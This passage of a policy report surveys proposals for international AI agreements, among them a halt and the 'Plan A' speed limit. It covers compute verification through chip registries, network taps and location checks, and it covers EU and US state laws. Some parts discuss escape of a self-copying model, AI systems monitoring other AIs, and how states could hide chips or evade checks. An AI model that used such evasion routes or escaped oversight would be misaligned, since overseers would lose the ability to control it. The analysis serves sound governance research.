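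The draft may even be too permissive. It leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run. Dismantling the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but Scher and colleagues judged this too costly. They thought their limits would be enough if governments adopted them in 2025. They also warned that once a model is dangerous to use, or can do much of AI research itself, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Models have become much more capable since then, so the argument for acting early is now harder to apply.

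### Plan A: a shared speed limit

The AI Futures Project doubts that a halt could last long enough. Its own proposal, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a detailed story in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, intended as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" (*First look*, 2026).

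In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by project contributor Scott Alexander, explains how they would carry out the deal. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The planners think they could trace 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres that both countries can audit. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, buyers and data centres all have to register and accept inspections, and compares this with ordinary product regulation.

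Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. For the next several years, huge numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside secure data centres. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Development beyond this level restarts in 2040, though Alexander thinks governments should wait until 2100 if alignment proves that hard.

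Plan A differs from the halt in two ways. It makes all AI research public, so that every government can see what developers are doing and dozens of companies in many countries can reach the frontier. It also lets each side destroy the other's computing capacity, but a side that does so loses its own. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and counts on it to deter both countries from abandoning the deal.

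Even this slowdown would change life very fast. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that in the story the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Such growth threatens the deal because it could shift the balance between the two countries. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise ninefold in ten years. The two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

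Near the end of the plan, governments give the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers to AI systems they consider fully aligned, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. This is meant to stop a human leader from starting a war or a coup. But if the governments were wrong about alignment, the mistake would be almost impossible to correct, and the result would be the loss of control that the plan is meant to prevent.

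### Who would settle a dispute?

Plan A has many rules about chips but few about how governments would make decisions. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. American regulators think the method is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The American president calls Xi, they argue and threaten each other, and both countries ban the method. More generally, countries ban a practice when most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it is unsafe.

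The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half an agreement because it lacks a proper procedure for settling disputes. Treaties normally give governments an alternative to raw power, as the World Trade Organization's rules do. Under this plan, if the phone call fails, the only remaining option is to destroy each other's data centres. A better procedure is hard to design with only two main members, because neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote. One of the plan's writers replied that public research and mutual deterrence would still improve on the present situation, and invited critics to suggest something better. But a government would have to accept a definite new danger to its economy to reduce an uncertain one, so the lack of a dispute procedure could easily keep it from signing.

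The threat of destruction also has the same weakness as mutual assured AI malfunction, because a dangerous AI project is harder to recognise than a missile launch. The critique adds that a country less dependent on AI chips could destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage, even if nobody had broken the rules.

Without this deterrent, a failed deal could leave the world worse off. While the deal lasts, countries add chips and hold back the most dangerous methods. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal then collapsed, the race would be much faster than if governments had never slowed down. This would matter little if the original race was almost certain to cause extinction, but if the risk was only 10%, Plan A could make things much worse. New chips cause a similar problem for the joint pause in Gan's model.

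According to Alexander, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's growth equation gives a broadly similar answer. A project with 1.5% of the leader's initial compute, all of it used for research and with no new chips, would take about 15 years to reach the level of top experts without outside help. But under Plan A, it would have help from public research and the latest models, which everyone can use. If that help let the project start halfway up Gan's capability scale, it would need less than four years. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that the planners had differing intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

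### Who would gain from Plan A?

The planners expect China to sign because it would otherwise fall behind. Their critic doubts this, since China trails by only months in AI and leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. The writer who replied conceded that the argument would weaken if China caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

At present the United States would give up more than China under a deal to publish all research. *Total research transparency would be nice* raises the objection that publication would wipe out much of what AI companies own and a large part of the American lead over China. The loss would be permanent, because if the deal failed after two years, the United States could take back control of its chips but could not make the published research secret again.

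Plan A might also concentrate power, although the planners try to spread it among companies and countries. Inspectors would need access to data centres that would handle most of the economy's decisions. According to the critique, companies could promise not to record users' requests on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that promise. Plan A also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running a strong model at home. The planners answer that a secret race would lead to worse surveillance, and that Plan A could work with more privacy and without the ban. But the two governments could agree to drop the privacy rules, since neither needs them to keep the other in check.

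Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. This is more than they would get under the halt, and it would ease their choice between dependency and weakness. But Alexander describes them as observers who only "sort-of" vote, and the United States and China could later reduce their share. The public research would be their best protection because nobody could take it back.

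### The designs compared

| | Safety in parallel | Conditional treaty | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Scher and colleagues' halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | US and China | Must include both | Any country with certified rules | US and China first, then nearly all | US and China first, then others |
| **Who decides** | Each country alone | Each decides whether to join | Agency certifies national rules | Executive Council | Bargaining, weighted by power |
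| **Limits** | None | Whatever the text sets | National rules for large training runs | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research bans | Shared capability ceiling, with a pause from about 2035 |
| **Enforcement** | None | Needs separate verification | No chips for countries without certified rules | Inspections, sanctions, then disruption | Joint audits and threat to destroy compute |
| **Way out** | Stop talking | Not bound until the named countries join | Leave and lose chip imports | When alignment is solved | Restart in 2040, or later if unsafe |
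| **Main objection** | Too weak | One country can block it | Little hold over China | No political will | No procedure for disputes |

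## Engineering studies of verification

A treaty can forbid training runs above a certain size, but each government will want to know whether the other obeys. *Verification* means checking this without relying on trust. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of violation. A country might do forbidden work in a declared data centre, for instance by training a new model on chips that it says are serving customers, or it might run an undeclared data centre. Inspectors would have to look for both, because closely monitoring declared chips achieves little if there is a large secret stock elsewhere, and even a perfect count of chips does not reveal what they compute.

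Engineers concentrate on chips because data and algorithms are much easier to hide. Large training runs use a lot of electricity, governments can withhold advanced chips, and the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) is a rough measure of the work that went into a model. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that developers will probably depend on compute even more as models become more capable. Other kinds of AI would be harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

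*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware methods and rates each as deployable now, near-term (it needs engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings are based on published literature rather than new tests.

| Method | What it can detect | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry and trade data** | Chips that go missing between factory and owner | Who owns how many chips | Trade data now, registry near-term |
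| **Site inspection** | Undeclared hardware at a known site | The site's layout and security | Now |
| **Power and heat monitoring** | Large undeclared data centres | Little beyond the site's existence | Now for rough detection |
| **Location check** | A chip that is not where its owner says | The position of each chip, including military ones | Near-term in software |
| **Network taps and re-running** | Undeclared work on declared chips | User data, code and research methods | Pilot on one rack of servers |
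| **Features built into chips** | Too much computation, or a forbidden kind | Depends on the design | Mostly requires research |

*Readiness follows Ansari, except for network taps, which the taxonomy does not rate separately.*

The verification methods that work today mostly count chips or give inspectors access to buildings. Verifying a treaty would also require establishing what the chips had been used for, and most of the tools for that are still in development.

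### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it from owner to owner. Chips already in use are harder to track. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smuggled chips leave no formal records, and that governments might keep chips in military data centres or stockpile them before a ban. Customs data can show suspicious flows through third countries, but not where every chip ended up.

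Inspectors can visit declared sites, count the machines and compare serial numbers with the registry, but they can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing from standing next to it. Ansari rates ordinary inspections as ready, but rates the most demanding kind, which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring, as not yet feasible.

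Governments can look for undeclared sites using satellite images, heat signatures and electricity records. The largest data centres are easy to spot, but a complete list is difficult to compile even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI's public map, which draws on satellite images and building permits, covered only about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. Intelligence agencies could do better, especially with informants.

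Smaller projects are much harder to detect. Training BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, which could easily go unnoticed in an industrial site's demand. Electricity use also doesn't show whether computers are running AI or a weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often this kind of detection raises false alarms. The think tank IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute that do not require another country's consent. Such methods would avoid some of the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe, because no foreign inspectors would enter a sensitive site.

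Location checks could show whether a registered chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is at most 1,500 km away. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away. Servers in several directions can narrow down the chip's location, perhaps enough to distinguish Texas from Shanghai but not one building from the next.

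Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the chip's replies. But someone who extracted the key could send signed replies from another location, and even a genuine reply doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Barnett also wants governments to require the check to stay on at all times, because an owner who can turn it off can move the chip without being detected.

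### Checking what declared chips do

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya, proposes adding network taps to existing data centres. These devices copy the data passing through a cable. The owner declares what work the chips did, and the taps record a short mathematical fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, so the owner cannot change the record later. The inspecting country then picks pieces of work at random, and the owner supplies the data for them to a sealed facility, where other computers repeat the work. If the results do not match the recorded fingerprints, the declaration was false.

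Inspectors would only have to re-run a small sample. If they checked one piece of work in every 1,000, a country would have about an even chance of escaping notice after 700 undeclared pieces, and a 5% chance after 3,000. Large training runs involve far more steps than that, so they would be very hard to hide from a system that worked as designed.

According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, the recorded traffic could show that a data centre runs only approved models, that no unreported training is under way, and that safety testers examined the real model rather than a decoy. A company's published totals would reveal much less. In the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as the share of compute used for training, would not be enough.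 That is a serious problem for voluntary plans in which companies report how they divide their compute.

The same traffic contains users' requests and companies' research methods, so the sealed facility must not leak. Engineers think they can physically restrict leaks to around one kilobit a second, which would protect trained models far better than the ideas behind them. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, or about eight trillion bits, would take 250 years to get out, while ten pages of text describing a new training method could get out in about four minutes.

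A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid this exposure by letting the owner prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. In one small experiment, though, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation, so inspectors could ask for proofs of only a tiny sample of the work.

A simpler approach is to slow the connections between chips. Chips constantly exchange large model updates during training, but exchange much less data when they only answer questions. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence suggests low-bandwidth cables that would let a data centre run existing models but not train large new ones. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day. However, newer training methods exchange data less often. *Can governments quickly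 and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, because training by trial and error needs little communication.

These systems are still at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the hardware company Amodo is building, with taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. This is better evidence than a demonstration in which everyone cooperates, although the account comes from the builders.

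Laboratory results so far are mixed. Software that uses signals such as power draw and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to disguise their work. Amodo tested a way to prove that a rack's memory is empty, which would stop an owner from secretly building up a new model there. The test took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes uncleared.

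No one has yet demonstrated a complete verification system in a large data centre against a hostile government. IFP has proposed building a fully verifiable data centre to find out what works. The field is very small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people who mostly agreed on what to build first, but reports that mainland China has essentially no researchers working on AI verification for treaties. That shortage could become a political obstacle, because Beijing is unlikely to allow American-designed devices into its data centres unless its own engineers can examine them.

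### Features built into chips

Chips could also do some of the checking themselves. The H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. The H100 also has a secure area that can prove which program is running. Ansari reports that this protection does not yet work across many chips, and frontier training uses thousands.

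A more ambitious design puts a second processor in a sealed case with each AI chip. It would monitor all data going in and out, count the operations, and erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. Another design spreads about 10,000 small off-switches across the chip that together would take up less than 1% of an H100. The chip would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed a digital licence.

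Neither design has been built. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If the work began now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Under Plan A, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, so they could not rely on these chips at the start.

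The features would also have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips. A well-equipped laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but Ansari thinks it would be impractical to do this to thousands. A greater danger is that someone secretly changes the design before the factory makes a whole series of chips. Ansari therefore recommends features that leave evidence of tampering, rather than waiting for hardware that nobody can break. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and report any damage.

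Off-switches raise a harder political problem, because whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Several governments could share that power, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. A country that feared having its computers shut off during a crisis might prefer taps and inspectors, even if they revealed more.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

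Even perfect monitoring of large data centres would become less useful as algorithms improved. The draft halt would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP but allow 16 unmonitored H100s. If each chip runs at 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 29,000 chip-days. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish in about a month, while 16 chips would need about five years.

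The five-year estimate assumes that methods stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year. At that rate, the same capability would need one thirty-sixth of the compute after two years, and the 16 chips could reach it in about 50 days.

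| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for 16 chips after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20 months | 7 months |
| 6-fold | 10 months | 50 days |
| 16-fold | 4 months | 7 days |
| 60-fold | 30 days | 12 hours |

*Time needed to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP that uses today's methods.*

The threefold estimate comes from older research on models up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, based on how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. One reader commented on the post that this result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used unusually large amounts of compute for the capability they got, so later models could beat them easily without much progress in algorithms. The sixfold estimate seems a more reasonable basis for planning, although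 a limit could last for years or only months depending on which estimate is right.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). At about the same time, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on social media that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A rule that singles out models above 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny would therefore miss some of the strongest models in the world.

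With today's methods, 16 chips would need about 500 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But if compute needs kept falling sixfold a year, in about three and a half years the same chips could match that run within a year.

This calculation probably exaggerates what a small cluster could do, because some algorithms save a lot of compute in large runs and little in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which the same technique makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. Memory also limits small clusters. Sixteen H100s hold about 1.3 terabytes, while training a trillion-parameter model requires roughly 10 to 20 terabytes.

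Developers might get around the size limit by spreading a training run over many small sites. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but these models are far below the frontier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines how regulators could respond. One option is to limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their computing speed.

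Governments could also base limits on *pretraining loss* instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on such limits. They would not weaken as algorithms improved, because loss measures the result of training rather than its inputs. But Kaplan warns that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Inspectors would also need access to the model to check its loss.

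### Checking limits on research

If better algorithms can offset a limit on chips, a long halt has to slow research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 methods governments could use to check this. The main difficulty is that early experiments are small. About half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

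Inspectors have a better chance of detecting new methods when researchers try to use them. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale. Under a halt, nearly all large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors, or their software, could review the code for each training run there and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still invent something, but it could not easily use it in a large data centre.

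For known AI companies, Scher recommends automated reviews that would check code and the work that AI models do, and report only possible violations. Inspectors could also work permanently inside the companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. A voluntary version may come sooner. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But they would report on one company, and to the public rather than to a rival government.

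To find secret projects, Scher relies mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer similar rewards and give asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests international search warrants. The treaty banning chemical weapons already allows short-notice inspections at any site in any member country, which the country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

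Making the research illegal would deter many people even before any inspections. Scher guesses that total effort might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would reduce a sixfold yearly gain to about 1.2-fold. After two years, the 16 chips would still need around three and a half years for their run, compared with 50 days if research had continued at full speed. This is a strong argument for restricting research in a long agreement, even if some people evade the restrictions.

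Limits on chips would themselves slow research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Cutting research compute to a tenth while keeping labour constant would slow progress to about 35% of its former speed. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Governments that monitor large data centres could therefore get part of the benefit of limiting research without watching individual researchers so closely.

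AI systems could undermine these measures by doing the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but few people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for this reason. Constant monitoring would be easier to justify for AI systems than for people, but inspectors could only monitor systems running on chips they know about. Scher also warns that governments could abuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

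### Can Plan A be verified?

Plan A relies on many of these methods, and critics have examined it more closely than most proposals. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman rejects the claim that the plan's verification is "trustless", since each government would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman notes that the plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, though by its own assessment many essential systems do not exist yet.

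The planners acknowledge these gaps and have published a list of the remaining work. But Friedman's main objection is political. Monitoring can show that a country broke a rule, but it gives no country a reason to keep accepting the rules as its power grows. Plan A relies on the threat to destroy compute to provide that reason, so better sensors would not answer the objection.

A more technical criticism is that re-running a piece of work proves that a particular program produced a particular result, but does not show whether the program was training a model. One planner replied that data centres would run only approved programs with approved models, so inspectors would check both against a list. That should work for data centres that only run models for customers. It would be harder where companies were still training models up to the agreed ceiling, because inspectors would have to approve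 new training programs too.

Critics also worry that the re-running facility would leak secrets. The planner agreed that this is a problem, but said it matters less in Plan A because research would be public anyway. This reply does not cover users' private data, which would pass through the same machines. To speed up the memory test, the planner suggested keeping disks outside the racks, which might reduce the time from a day to about 43 minutes, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

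The hardest criticism to answer is that Plan A limits what people do with large data centres but keeps research on algorithms public, so someone might discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The planners reply that governments would steer companies towards larger training runs rather than better algorithms, and that companies would invest less in discoveries they could not keep secret. Both might slow progress, but a hidden project could still use everything that others published. Scher's restrictions address this danger more directly, but they would limit scientific freedom much more.

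### How long governments can wait

Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agree that they should. Barnett lists 15 developments that could cause this. Five are almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new kinds of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the escape of one that can run and copy itself without people.

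Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would therefore have to monitor even very small clusters. Ordering the model's deletion would not solve the problem, because the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

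Ansari sees a similar time limit in the chip supply. The registries and built-in features described above rely on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is working to end its dependence on those companies. If other countries build their own supply chains before the features are ready, no small group of governments could make everyone adopt them.

Barnett cannot say when any of these opportunities will disappear, and concedes there may be no clear warning. Some sceptics think controlling AI through its hardware was never realistic. Ansari cites one who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governments could govern it only by controlling all computing. This argument seems too pessimistic about today's largest training runs, which still depend on enormous, visible data centres. It would be more convincing if small, scattered clusters could handle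 such runs.

Barnett advises governments to prepare now without stopping development. They would find out where existing chips are, require location checks on new ones, pay for research on monitoring, and make companies report dangerous capabilities. They would also encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them. Most of this costs little compared with a halt and would be useful under any of the agreements above. However, renting would leave smaller countries more dependent on the governments and companies that own the data centres.

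## Whether one jurisdiction's laws change AI development elsewhere

Even without a treaty, other governments may be able to influence AI developers in the United States and China through their own laws, because those developers want customers abroad. How much influence these governments have depends on what a law tries to change.

A country can most easily control what companies sell within its borders. Italy, for example, can stop a company from offering a chatbot to Italians. Changing the design of a product sold worldwide is harder, because the company can make a separate version for the country with the strict rule. Development of models that never enter the market is the hardest to influence from abroad. A laboratory in California or Hangzhou might train a model and use it only for its own research, and loss of control could begin there.

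### When companies apply a foreign rule everywhere

Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the European Union (EU) shapes business worldwide without needing other countries' cooperation. The effect is *de facto* when companies choose to follow EU rules outside Europe, and *de jure* when other governments copy those rules.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. A company first decides whether to stay in Europe and, if it stays, whether to sell its European version everywhere. Suppose a rule makes a model refuse more requests, and selling that model outside Europe would lose the company $30 million in sales. If a second version would cost $100 million to train, test and maintain, the company saves $70 million by selling the European version to everyone. But if the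 rule only requires a label that a programmer can switch on for European users, a second version costs almost nothing and other customers never see the label.

Bradford's five conditions describe when the strict rule wins this contest.

A jurisdiction's market must be large for its laws to change AI development elsewhere. The EU has about 450 million people, and a company that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, the maximum fine equals 15% of its annual European revenue. Leaving would cost far more, so most companies will stay. Some might still risk a fine if obeying the rules would delay a major model by months.

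The regulator also needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. The EU's record here is mixed. The law firm Cooley reports that technical standards for high-risk AI were not ready in time, so companies did not know how to prove compliance. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would handle enforcement, according to Gao Ya (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of Real Enforcement"). Oversight of the most advanced models depends less on these offices, because the EU's central AI Office supervises those models.

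A jurisdiction's rules can change AI development elsewhere only if they are stricter than the rules there, because otherwise companies have nothing to change. EU rules are stricter than American federal policy, which Caixin Global describes as voluntary cooperation with developers.

For one jurisdiction's rule to change AI development elsewhere, customers must also be unable to escape it. Bradford's argument works best for consumer goods, because European shoppers stay where they are even if a factory moves abroad. AI customers can switch to an open-weight model. In a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Zhang Ying (2026) reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model.

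Finally, it must be expensive to make separate versions, which depends greatly on the rule. A developer can easily add a filter or a warning for one region, but it cannot protect a model's weights from theft in Europe alone. A company also has only one management, so changes to how it manages risk would apply worldwide. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the EU's code must decide who oversees, owns and monitors risks, and who provides independent assurance.

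Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was most likely for "high-risk" products such as medical devices and software that manages workers. They were less sure about the general models behind such products, for which the EU's proposed law had no specific rules. The EU later added duties for general models, and these now apply. It postponed the high-risk rules, so the prediction they were most confident in remains untested.

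### What the EU requires

Few laws deal with an extreme risk as directly as the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task, have had to document their models, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists as testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models must address loss of human control.

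The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was above that threshold in 2023, but DeepSeek's R1 was below it in 2025. A model below the threshold is classed as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designates it.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the European market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, an amendment the EU published in July 2026, kept these dates but moved the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

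The EU AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world if they put AI on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. A Chinese or American developer therefore cannot avoid the Act by training outside the EU.

### Who signed, and who stayed away

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign when the code opened in the summer of 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI had accepted only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance another way.

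Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August. Zhang thinks that signing could bring them European business but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their most advanced weights, and that staying out makes compliance more expensive and leaves them no say in how the EU interprets its rules.

Chinese AI companies may gain customers without signing. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. Zhang attributes part of this demand to American policy. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and one of the models, Fable 5, briefly went offline around the world. Washington later lifted the controls, but European companies had learned that they could suddenly lose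 access to an American supplier's models.

A Chinese developer may reject a European regulator's jurisdiction, as DeepSeek did in January 2025. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked the chatbot, but anyone in Italy could still download the model.

### California and New York

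American states have a different kind of influence, because most of the companies they regulate are American and many of the largest are based in California. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
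|---|---|---|---|
| **Main safety duties apply to** | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission names | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| **Start** | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
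| **Largest fine** | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Both state laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for testing for and limiting catastrophic risks. They do not require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

The fines are small relative to a large company's revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so the laws depend mainly on publicity and on companies not wanting to be caught breaking their own promises.

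Most Claude models released in 2026 already fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should stay useful a little longer.

Neither state could easily enforce its law against a laboratory in China with no American office. Many Chinese developers may also fall below the laws' compute or revenue thresholds.

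### What has changed so far

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, before either the EU's code or California's law existed, which suggests that these laws did not prompt the frameworks. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but such a comparison does not show which practices OpenAI would have dropped without the code. The laws probably matter more for keeping frameworks in place than for creating them, because a company under competitive pressure can no longer quietly abandon its own.

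Companies have also responded to EU rules by delaying or withholding products there. Apple released its main AI features in the EU about five months later than in the United States, and blamed a European competition law. In 2024 Meta withheld its new Llama models that could process images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. In both cases the company kept developing the technology and released it elsewhere. These disputes were about competition and data protection rather than catastrophic risk, but they show that regulating a large market does not guarantee a worldwide change.

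Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 had a more mixed result. OpenAI gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data and added an age check in Italy. In the same weeks it let users everywhere turn off their chat history, though it may have planned this anyway. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. A national block can push a company to negotiate, but many users will find ways around it in the meantime.

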